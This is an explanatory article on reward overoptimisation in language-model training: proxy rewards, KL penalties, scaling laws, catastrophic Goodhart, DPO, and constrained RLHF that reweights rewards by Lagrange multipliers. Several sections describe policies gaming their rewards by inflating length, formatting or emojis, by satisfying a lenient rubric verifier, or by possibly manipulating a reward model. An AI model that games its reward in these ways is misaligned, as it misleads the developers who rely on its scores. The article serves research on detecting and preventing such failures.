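# Reward overoptimisation and the adaptive reweighting of proxy rewards when training plateaus

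## What is a proxy reward, and what does it mean for training to plateau?

Developers first train a language model to continue text, then train it further to make it useful. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning. The model, called the policy at this stage, writes responses, and a scoring procedure gives each response a number, called the reward. An optimiser then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

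Sometimes a program can compute the reward, for instance by running unit tests on code. No such program exists for most of what people want from an assistant, because nobody can write down what makes an answer helpful. Developers therefore train against a proxy reward, a measurable score used in place of the quality they want. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to train a model that can follow instructions, collect people's preferences and fit a scoring model to them, then optimise the first model to score well on the second.

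Overoptimisation happens when a model is optimised so much that its score keeps rising while its true quality falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimised model does improve by that measure, but the measure is an imperfect guide to quality.

Engineers say that training has plateaued when a rising curve goes flat. Which curve they mean matters a great deal because of how the reward is produced and how the optimiser uses it.

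### From comparisons to scores

Annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. To turn many such choices into a scoring function, developers take a language model and attach a small output layer that produces a single number for a whole response. This is the reward model. They fit it with a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives response A the score a and response B the score b, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

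P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The predicted probability that the annotator picks A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice, so it is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. Training adjusts the scores to make this loss small across all the comparisons.

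The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had to shift every reward model they used so that the untrained policy's scores averaged zero, which let them compare scores across models.

### Optimising against the score

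The simplest way to optimise against a proxy reward is best-of-n sampling, which does not change the policy. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The optimisation gets stronger as n increases.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the policy itself. For each response, it estimates an advantage, which is how much better the response scored than a second network, the value function, has learned to predict. PPO raises the probability of tokens (the word fragments a model writes) with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. To limit each step, PPO stops updating a token once its probability has moved by more than a set fraction, say 20 per cent, in the intended direction, until the policy has written a fresh batch.

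Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value function. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the group supplies the expectation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If four responses have rewards of 2, 4, 4 and 6, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Rewards of 0.92, 0.94, 0.94 and 0.96 give the same advantages, because GRPO's advantages depend on the order and relative spacing of rewards within a group, not on their absolute level. Differences of a few hundredths, which may be just noise in the reward model, can therefore drive as strong an update as differences of whole points. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

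### How far the policy has moved

Researchers usually measure how much optimisation a policy has undergone by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy. To estimate it, they sample responses from the trained policy, take the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the initial policy, and average the results. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. If the trained policy's responses are typically ten times as likely as they were under the initial policy, the divergence is about 2.3 nats (the natural logarithm of 10).

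For best-of-n, the KL divergence is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n. Picking the best of 1,000 responses gives about 6 nats, and picking the best of 60,000 gives only about 10. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reaches a far higher KL than best-of-n for a similar gain in reward, so KL is a good measure for following one method through training but a poor one for comparing two methods.

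A KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting from the initial policy by subtracting a multiple of the divergence between them from the optimiser's objective. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward, while GRPO implementations add it to the loss. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) instead maximise the proxy reward subject to a ceiling on the divergence. Neither method makes the proxy more accurate. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had about the same effect on true quality as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Lambert notes that many developers who train models to reason using automatically checkable answers have stopped using the penalty.

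### Several rewards at once

One score rarely covers everything a developer cares about, so many systems use a composite reward, a weighted sum of several:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ.

Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, train a model to write peer reviews of computer-science papers, using the sum of four rewards. The first measures how closely the review resembles a human expert's, on a scale from −2 to 2. A format reward, from −0.5 to 1.5, checks for five section headings and a length between 2,000 and 10,000 characters. A tool reward gives 1 for a moderate number of literature searches, −1 for none and −0.6 for any other number. The last checks that citations match the reference list and that the model retrieved every paper it cites.

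The sum has no explicit weights, but the range of each reward acts as an implicit one, because a reward with a wide range can move the total further than a reward with a narrow one. These models train with a close relative of GRPO that keeps its group-standardised advantage, so a reward's influence depends on how much it varies among responses to the same prompt. Suppose all four responses in a group earn the full 1.5 for format. The format reward then adds the same constant to each total, subtracting the group mean removes it, and the advantages depend only on the other rewards. Doubling or halving the weight on format would change nothing in that group, because the weight matters only when some response gets the format wrong. So even if a developer fixes the weights at the start, the influence of each reward shifts as the policy improves at some things faster than at others.

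Weights also set an exchange rate between rewards. With weights of 2 and 1, the optimiser will give up almost two points of the second reward to gain one point of the first. The rate hardly matters when a change improves both rewards, but when they conflict, as thoroughness and brevity do in a long enough answer, it determines what kind of answer the policy learns to write. To choose the rate well, a developer would need to know which mixture gives the best true quality, which is difficult because developers use the composite precisely when they can't measure true quality directly.

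### Three curves that can go flat

| Curve | Visible during training? | What a flat stretch may mean |
|---|---|---|
| One component reward | Yes, at every step | The policy has mastered what the component measures; or responses to the same prompt all score alike and the signal is exhausted; or further gains would cost too much of another reward |
| Total proxy reward | Yes, at every step | Every component has levelled off; or one rises while another falls; or the KL penalty cancels any further gain |
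| True quality | Only through a separate evaluation, if anyone runs one | The policy can do no better; or the proxy has stopped tracking quality and may itself still be rising |

Mastery is the easiest case to recognise when a reward has a known upper bound. A reward is saturated when its average is close to that bound. On held-out papers, the trained reviewer of Su and colleagues scored 1.5000 for format and 1.0000 for tool use, the most that either formula allows. The model they started from had already scored 1.49 for format, so that score could hardly rise during training. The average resemblance reward, converted to its −2 to 2 scale, rose from roughly −0.46 to −0.18. That leaves more than half the range as headroom, the share of a reward's range that the policy has not yet gained. Mastery extends only to what the formula checks, so a review can have five headings and the right length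 and still be wrong about the paper.

An exhausted reward signal can look the same on a chart but calls for a different remedy. For example, *Stable-Layers* (2026), a paper on an image model that splits pictures into editable layers, uses another model as a judge to score each result. Once the worst defects had gone, the judge's scores bunched into a narrow band, and the policy had little left to learn from even though the images could still improve. Adding a second pass, in which the judge scored the candidates side by side, restored the differences between scores. A measure of background quality rose from 0.611 to 0.637 over 200 steps with the second pass and fell to 0.587 without it. These are small gaps from single runs, but their direction fits how GRPO works, since it can rescale a narrow spread of scores but can't recover an ordering that is missing from them.

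The same experiment shows that a flat total reward may not mean the model has stopped improving. The reward rose from about 0.70 to 0.83 in the first hundred steps and then stayed level, while held-out measures of image quality kept improving. *Stable-Layers* attributes this to candidates in a group improving together. The side-by-side scoring probably contributes, since scores based on comparing candidates with one another need not rise when all of them get better. Stopping the run or changing the reward at the first sign of a plateau would have lost the later improvement.

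A flat average alone cannot separate these cases, but the spread of rewards within each group helps. If there is no spread and the average is at the upper bound, this suggests mastery. If there is no spread and the average is well below the upper bound, this suggests that the policy fails every time or that the scorer cannot tell the responses apart. If there is plenty of spread and the average still stays flat, a conflict with another reward or with the KL penalty is a better guess. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book based on runs on one or a few graphics processors, gives similar advice. It recommends checking the variance within groups first when the reward is stuck at zero, and asking whether the model can do the task at all when the reward is above zero but the solve rate is flat.

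The training dashboard has no equivalent signal for true quality. *EvalStop* (2026), on scheduling training jobs that share hardware, ranks the available signals by how close they are to what people want. The training loss is furthest away, the reward model's score is nearer, and an evaluation on separate tasks is nearest but arrives late and is noisy. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that the reward and KL curves together give no sign that quality has begun to fall, and that production teams often skip the separate evaluation or run it only on the final version. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A component can likewise pass its proxy point, the value beyond which raising it lowers true quality, well before it levels off.

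A developer who has a held-out score can compare it with the training reward. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) rescales the two curves to remove differences in starting point and scale, then plots one against the other. If both approach their plateaus at the same pace, the plot is a straight diagonal, and if the held-out score lags, the plot sags below it. The plots for two models trained with groups of four responses, Nemotron-Mini-4B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, fell well below the diagonal. The plot shows a lag but not its cause, which could also be ordinary overfitting. The reliability of the held-out score also depends on the method used to compute it.

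### The gold reward as a stand-in for true quality

Studying overoptimisation requires measuring true quality repeatedly during training, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as the better response, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The policy never trained on the gold reward, but the researchers could compute it at any point, so they could see it rise and then fall while the proxy score kept rising.

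Aouad and colleagues use the same design with recent models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion, and they use up to 300,000 comparisons over 1,000 prompts.

The gold model is still a reward model, with errors of its own. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up captures the mismatch between the proxy and gold models but not the one between the gold model and what people intend. They also warn that reward models tend to resemble one another. If the proxy and gold models share a weakness, such as overrating long answers, a policy that exploits it will score well on both, even if a person would see the extra length as padding. All their models came from the GPT-3 family, which makes shared weaknesses more likely. Aouad and colleagues pair a Llama-based gold model with Qwen proxies, which may reduce the overlap.

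An older design, described by Lambert, doesn't use a gold model. Researchers split one set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised against the first model and checked the results with the second. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This method detects errors specific to one half of the data, but if the annotators preferred confident answers to accurate ones, both reward models will have learned the same preference.

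## Why does optimising a learned reward eventually lower true quality?

Gao and colleagues optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against their proxy reward models and scored it with the gold model as it moved further from its starting point. The gold reward first rose and then fell, and a formula with two constants fits the curve.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which it scored 0.23 and the gold model scored 0.48. From a hundred answers, the same proxy picked a description of a tornado, which it scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34. Single prompts are erratic. The answer picked from 30,000, about potholes, scored well on both models. The pattern of rising proxy scores and falling gold scores therefore shows clearly only in an average over many prompts.

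### Two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, and let R be the gain in gold reward over the initial policy. The fitted curves are

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d).

The constant a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how soon it stops rising. Both depend on the reward model, and their values for one method don't apply to the other.

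For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), with a value of a²/(4b). If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL of 6.25 nats, with a gold reward of 1.25. The KL of best-of-n is about ln n − 1, so reaching this peak means picking from about 1,400 responses.

Gold reward falls slowly after this peak as n increases, because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. With the same constants, the best of 60,000 responses still has a gold reward of 1.16. The gain disappears at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion responses to reach.

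For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold reward is a − b − b ln d, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The reward therefore peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals bd. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, it peaks at 1.36 when the KL is about 7.4 nats and falls back to zero at about 55 nats. A training run can get that far unintentionally. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps.

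The best-of-n formula is better supported than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then used it to successfully predict the results up to n = 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula by trying several forms and keeping the one that fitted and extrapolated best. That formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they doubt that it holds near the start of training.

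### What moves the peak

Larger reward models postpone the decline. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same value of a for every reward model size, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A small drop in b has a large effect because b appears in an exponent. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example above raises the peak from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves it from 7.4 nats to 20.

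More preference data also helps, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training a reward model for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold score unchanged, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule linking the coefficients a and b to the amount of data.

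Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one. They start from an idealised problem in which the true quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a policy has to choose well using M comparisons and a KL budget of K. They prove that its average gain cannot exceed

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. The logarithm comes from a familiar fact about extremes: the best of m draws from a bell curve is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean, so each further gain requires many more draws. Comparisons carry information only about the responses that appear in them, and M comparisons involve at most 2M responses.

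The bound suggests that collecting more labels helps only a little. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 38 per cent, if p is close to 1 and the KL budget is large enough not to matter. The bound also suggests that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the budget is too small, the policy misses improvements that the data could support, while a larger budget lets it optimise on information that isn't in the comparisons.

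To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with each, for n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in those peaks, against 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. A curve in ln M did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, and only the results for larger proxies distinguished it from √(ln M). When the researchers added noise that flipped about a third of the labels, the fits dropped to around 95 or 96 per cent. These results all come from selecting or reweighting responses generated by a fixed policy. Nobody has yet tested the rule on a policy in training, or with human labels.

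Policy size seems to affect overoptimisation less than one might expect. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a better position and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. They acknowledge that two sizes are limited evidence for a trend.

### The KL penalty as a way of stopping early

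A KL penalty can keep the policy from moving so far from its starting point that quality falls. Gao and colleagues trained with a range of KL penalties and found that the curves of gold reward against KL coincided. A heavier penalty made a run settle at a smaller KL, but the run earned no more gold reward there than an unpenalised run did when it passed through the same KL. In this sense, the penalty worked like early stopping.

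The KL penalty also widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. At a given KL, penalised runs had a higher proxy reward but no measurable improvement in gold reward. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments. However, they used mostly default settings for PPO, and they say they have some evidence that the result is particularly sensitive to such choices. PPO's own limit on the size of each update also slows the growth of KL, but it seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, and they do not know why.

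Even with a penalty that slows optimisation, the developer still has to decide when to stop, which requires some estimate of how wrong the proxy is. KL alone is a poor guide. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimised severely at KL values where the 1 billion and 6.9 billion models did not immediately collapse. The learning rate also mattered, since every model overoptimised quickly at 10⁻⁶ but training stayed stable at 10⁻⁷.

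### Why noise cannot be the whole explanation

An imperfect proxy doesn't always lower true quality. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the gain levels off when the comparisons run out, but it doesn't fall. Their proof uses a proxy that scores each response by its expected true quality given the comparisons. These scores can be imprecise, but they have no systematic error for the policy to exploit, so the responses it picks are on average as good as their scores.

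Ordinary noise does open a gap between score and quality. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, both following bell curves with an average of zero. Among responses with a proxy score of x, the average gold reward is

x × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. Responses that score 2 are really worth 1 on average, and responses that score 4 are worth 2. Half of the apparent improvement is luck, because a high score is partly a sign of a good response and partly a sign of a lucky error. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant of the ways in which Goodhart's law operates. (The law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

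The fraction in that formula is positive however noisy the proxy is, so a higher proxy score always means a higher gold reward on average. Under the formula, the curve can flatten but not turn down. The measured curves do turn down, so the decline must have another cause.

The gold reward can fall while the proxy reward rises if the judge's bias varies from response to response, because training can then favour the responses that the judge overrates. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a paper on training language models against another model's grades, argues that a constant bias cannot have this effect. If a judge gives every answer a tenth of a point too much, the proxy curve sits a tenth of a point too high and nothing else changes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the gold reward plus noise plus a bias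 that depends on the response, for example on its length or on how much it flatters the user. In this model, "reward hacking", a common name for overoptimisation and related problems, is the period of training in which the bias term grows while the gold reward stays flat or falls.

### Responses unlike the training data

A reward model can easily learn to overvalue length. If annotators compare answers of 50 to 200 words, and the longer answer is usually better within this range, the model learns to favour longer answers. Nothing in its data shows that this benefit ends, so it will probably score an 800-word answer higher still. During training, the policy's answers improve as they grow from 100 to 200 words. But the reward keeps rising with length, so the policy goes on to produce longer answers that no annotator would have picked.

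Gao and colleagues think the downturn is mainly due to extremal Goodhart, in which the link between proxy and gold scores weakens as the policy changes and its responses drift away from those the reward model was trained on. They interpret the constant a as reflecting noise and b as reflecting this drift. On that reading, the smaller b of larger reward models means that they score unfamiliar responses more reliably. Gao and colleagues didn't test this interpretation of the fitted constants separately.

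*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process in current training, where the reward model's errors grow because the policy keeps changing while the reward model stays fixed. The paper lists length, markdown formatting and emojis among the patterns that policies exploit.

A correlation can also fail without any drift. For example, annotators may pick long answers because such answers tend to be informative. A policy that learns to add length then won't improve quality, even at ordinary lengths. Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like the effect of noise in their data, because optimisation goes into a feature that doesn't make answers better. They treat a policy that deliberately manipulates its reward model as a separate case. They say their models were too weak to do this, and that their curves may not extrapolate to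 models that can.

### Rare and very large errors

The KL penalty is based on the assumption that a policy close to the initial one can't do much harm. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this assumption fails for some kinds of reward error. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error and ask how common very large errors are. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a value t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows, and light-tailed if that probability falls at least exponentially fast, as it does for a normal distribution.

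Suppose the proxy reward's error is heavy-tailed, and under the initial policy it exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A new policy that behaves the same way, but produces such a response once in a thousand times, has an average proxy reward more than one point higher. Those responses are now a million times more likely, but still so rare that they add only about 0.001 × ln(1,000,000), or 0.014 nats, to the KL divergence.

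With larger errors, the policy can gain the same reward with less KL divergence. If it instead produces an error above one million once in a million responses, it gains at least as much reward with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. If the errors had an exponential tail, those above 1,000 would be so improbable to begin with that the same strategy would require about one nat, and raising the threshold wouldn't reduce that.

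Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the initial policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at a KL arbitrarily close to zero. Hardly any of its responses have changed, so its true quality is about what it was at the start. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. Increasing the KL penalty does not prevent it, because the KL being penalised can be made even smaller. The proof shows that such policies exist but does not establish whether training would find one. They think an ordinary penalty would more often let both reward and KL grow, and that a hard cap on KL is riskier. To raise proxy reward under a cap, a policy has to make its rare errors more extreme and reduce KL elsewhere, and giving up some true quality is an easy way to reduce it.

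In theory, if the error in the learned reward is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty makes true quality grow without bound.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. Rewards for responses written by a chat model were approximately normal, and so light-tailed, while one test on random strings of tokens was ambiguous. They also used an automated attack to search for strings whose Starling rewards were too high. A policy that used the best string it found one per cent of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward, despite a KL divergence of about 13 nats. The search was far from exhaustive, but heavy tails probably don't explain the decline in true quality with ordinary reward models.

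Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not have caused the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors are not independent, because the features that earn undeserved reward also lower quality. For example, an over-long answer earns undeserved reward and wastes the reader's time. This fits the account of drift and is the better explanation of the two curves, although Kwa and colleagues do not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

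Another of their examples shows that a proxy can fail even when it is right on average. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses but has large errors for mediocre ones. These errors average zero, so the proxy is unbiased at each level of quality. The highest scores still go mostly to mediocre responses with large positive errors, because exceptional responses are much rarer. Selecting harder for a high proxy score therefore never gets the policy past mediocre quality.

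A developer can rule out heavy tails by giving the reward an upper and lower limit. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can introduce a new error where the stakes are unbounded. For example, a trading system would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both fell below the lower limit.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. For any reward r, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the initial policy times e^(r/β). Solving for r gives the reward that a policy implies, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the initial policy's, plus a constant for each prompt. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons.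 The policy doesn't have to generate responses during training, and there is no reward model for it to exploit.

DPO also overoptimises, even though it doesn't train a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL penalty, β. As the gold standard, they used GPT-4's comparisons of the results with reference summaries. As KL divergence from the starting model increased, the win rate rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data and then declined. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two responses instead of an ever larger one,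 held up better, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fits these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fits about equally well, so we cannot distinguish the two shapes using these data.

Rafailov and colleagues explain this by pointing out that the loss leaves most of the policy undetermined. In their example, a prompt has three possible responses and the data contain only two comparisons. One annotator preferred the first response to the second, and another preferred the second to the first. The loss depends only on the balance between those two responses, so it is minimised whenever they are equally likely. A policy can achieve this by splitting its probability evenly between them, or by putting almost all of it on the third response,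 which no annotator judged, and dividing the rest equally. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved probability away from both compared responses and towards sequences that were not in the data.

Researchers disagree about whether DPO and PPO have the same overoptimisation problem. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that DPO overfits its training comparisons and favours unseen responses, whereas PPO exploits the errors of a separate reward model. In its tests, PPO overoptimised badly and DPO did better. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) still call DPO's problem over-optimisation, and attribute it to gaps in the preference data. DPO's guarantees require data that cover the responses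 of every policy that training might produce, which no dataset does.

The disagreement is partly about words. DPO trains no separate reward model, so a developer can't reduce overoptimisation by improving one. But with either method, optimisation moves the policy towards responses that the preference comparisons don't cover, and the metrics visible during training don't reveal the decline in quality. Rafailov and colleagues found no useful relation between a model's win rate and either its training loss or how often its implied reward agreed with the annotators.

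### Rubrics graded by current models

Much recent training replaces the reward model with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. A language model acting as verifier checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the response satisfies. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot have heavy tails. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) shows that optimising it can still lower true quality.

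Researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same responses. The researchers then counted how many of the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit were rejected by all three panel models.

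With the weak verifier, that share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. The policy increasingly learned to satisfy the verifier alone. The weak verifier typically erred by accepting responses that met only half of a two-part criterion, or by giving credit for a point that the response only hinted at. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on the medical questions. With the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend.

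The usual rise and fall in quality appeared on HealthBench, a separate test that grades medical answers with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak verifier scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, though its training reward kept rising until the end of the run. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the last check.

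Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that can be measured from the policy itself, without an outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rose and levelled off along with the panel's reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run) and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The evidence comes from four main runs, each with one random seed, plus similar results for the two larger policies.

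A better verifier did not solve the problem, because the rubric itself is a proxy. The panel of three judges compared the medical policy trained with the strong verifier against the untrained model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

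This may be because about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while under 9 per cent concerned errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead, so the policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational because they didn't retrain with rebalanced rubrics.

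Whether this run overoptimised depends on the gold standard. Its HealthBench score kept rising, but the panel, judging without a rubric, rated it worse at the end than at the start. The score may have kept rising because about three quarters of HealthBench's weight is on what an answer should contain.

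## How do constraints hold each reward at the point where it stops being useful?

Stopping training early is a reasonable defence against overoptimisation when there is only one reward. It works badly with a composite reward because the components reach their proxy points at different times. Stopping when the first component reaches its proxy point means missing further gains from the others, while continuing means overoptimising the first. Fixed weights have a similar weakness, since the best weights for a short run are not the best for a long one.

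In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) control each component reward separately. They first estimate each reward's proxy point, the value beyond which it stops being useful. They then train the policy to reach those values without exceeding them, adjusting the weight on each reward during training.

### Finding the proxy points

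In these small experiments, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, reads part of an everyday conversation from the DailyDialog dataset and writes the next utterance. One reward, METEOR, measures how closely this utterance matches the one in the original conversation, based on shared words, synonyms and phrasing. The other reward is 1 if a classifier assigns both utterances the same intent, such as informing or asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

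The gold reward is an average of six other automatic metrics, three for wording quality and three for text diversity. Moskovitz and colleagues wanted it to fall eventually as the policy optimised either proxy, and they say they were not trying to model human preferences. The experiments can therefore show whether constraints prevent overoptimisation when it occurs, but not how often it occurs or whether people would like the resulting replies.

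To find the proxy points, the researchers trained policies with PPO on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and plotted the gold reward against the proxy. In both cases, the gold reward rose and then fell, and they took the peak as the proxy point.

A proxy point found this way can be wrong if the two rewards are correlated. Suppose true quality is highest when both rewards equal 1 and falls with the squared distance from that point, and that training a policy on the first reward raises the second by half as much. When the first reward reaches 1, the second is only at 0.5. Further training overshoots the best value for the first reward but brings the second closer to its own, so quality keeps rising until the first is at 1.2 and the second at 0.6. A developer who saw only this run would set the first reward's threshold at 1.2, which is too high once the second reward has its own threshold.

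Moskovitz and colleagues therefore pooled the data from all the runs and fitted a smooth surface that predicts the gold reward from both proxies together. The highest point of this surface gave a joint proxy point that differed from the two values found separately. They attribute the difference to correlation between the rewards, but they tested only one pair, so we don't know how the proxy points would move if the correlation were stronger or weaker. The joint point is also a prediction, since no run had reached it. In the main experiments the thresholds were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

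### Turning proxy points into constraints

Let v₁ and v₂ be the policy's average METEOR and intent rewards, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be their thresholds. Let v₀ be the negative of the KL divergence from the initial policy, so that v₀ is highest when the policy hasn't moved. The training problem is then

maximise v₀ subject to v₁ ≥ θ₁ and v₂ ≥ θ₂.

The policy should reach both thresholds while staying as close as possible to where it started. This reverses the usual setup, in which the policy maximises the reward and a KL penalty limits how far it moves. Here the rewards matter only up to their thresholds. The objective is to stay close to the initial policy, so without the thresholds the best solution would be not to train.

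Gradient methods can't handle a hard requirement directly, so the researchers use a standard technique that turns each constraint into a term with an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier μ. The combined objective, called the Lagrangian, is

L = v₀ + μ₁(v₁ − θ₁) + μ₂(v₂ − θ₂).

Training adjusts the policy to increase L and adjusts the multipliers, which can't be negative, to decrease it. If the METEOR reward is below its threshold, v₁ − θ₁ is negative and L falls as μ₁ rises. Training therefore keeps raising μ₁, which gives METEOR more weight until the policy reaches the threshold. If the METEOR reward is above its threshold, L is smallest when μ₁ is zero, so METEOR drops out of the objective.

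The Lagrange multipliers serve as the weights in a composite reward, except that they are set during training. Many PPO implementations already set the KL penalty coefficient this way, raising it when the divergence is above a target and lowering it when the divergence is below, which amounts to using a Lagrange multiplier on KL.

### How the weights change during training

In each round, the policy writes replies to a batch of prompts, and the system scores them for METEOR, intent and KL. Each score has its own value function, and so its own advantages. The method combines these into a single advantage for each token and makes an ordinary PPO update. It then moves each multiplier in proportion to θ − v, the amount by which the reward falls short of its threshold. For example, METEOR's multiplier goes up if METEOR averages 0.19 against a threshold of 0.23, and intent's goes down if intent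 averages 0.50 against a threshold of 0.48.

In practice the multipliers were unstable, so Moskovitz and colleagues bounded them. They let μ take any value, positive or negative, and pass it through a sigmoid function to get a weight between 0 and 1:

w = 1 / (1 + e^−μ).

With two constraints, the mixed advantage is

A = (2 − w₁ − w₂)A₀ + w₁A₁ + w₂A₂,

where A₀ is the advantage for staying near the initial policy.

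Suppose METEOR has been below its threshold long enough for its multiplier to reach 2, while intent has been above its threshold and its multiplier has fallen to −2. The sigmoid converts these multipliers to weights of 0.88 for METEOR and 0.12 for intent. Together they take up 1 of the total weight of 2, which leaves 1 for staying near the initial policy. If both rewards were far below their thresholds for long enough, each would have a weight close to 1, and the weight on staying near the initial policy would approach zero. Almost all the weight would go to staying near the initial policy if both rewards were well above their thresholds.

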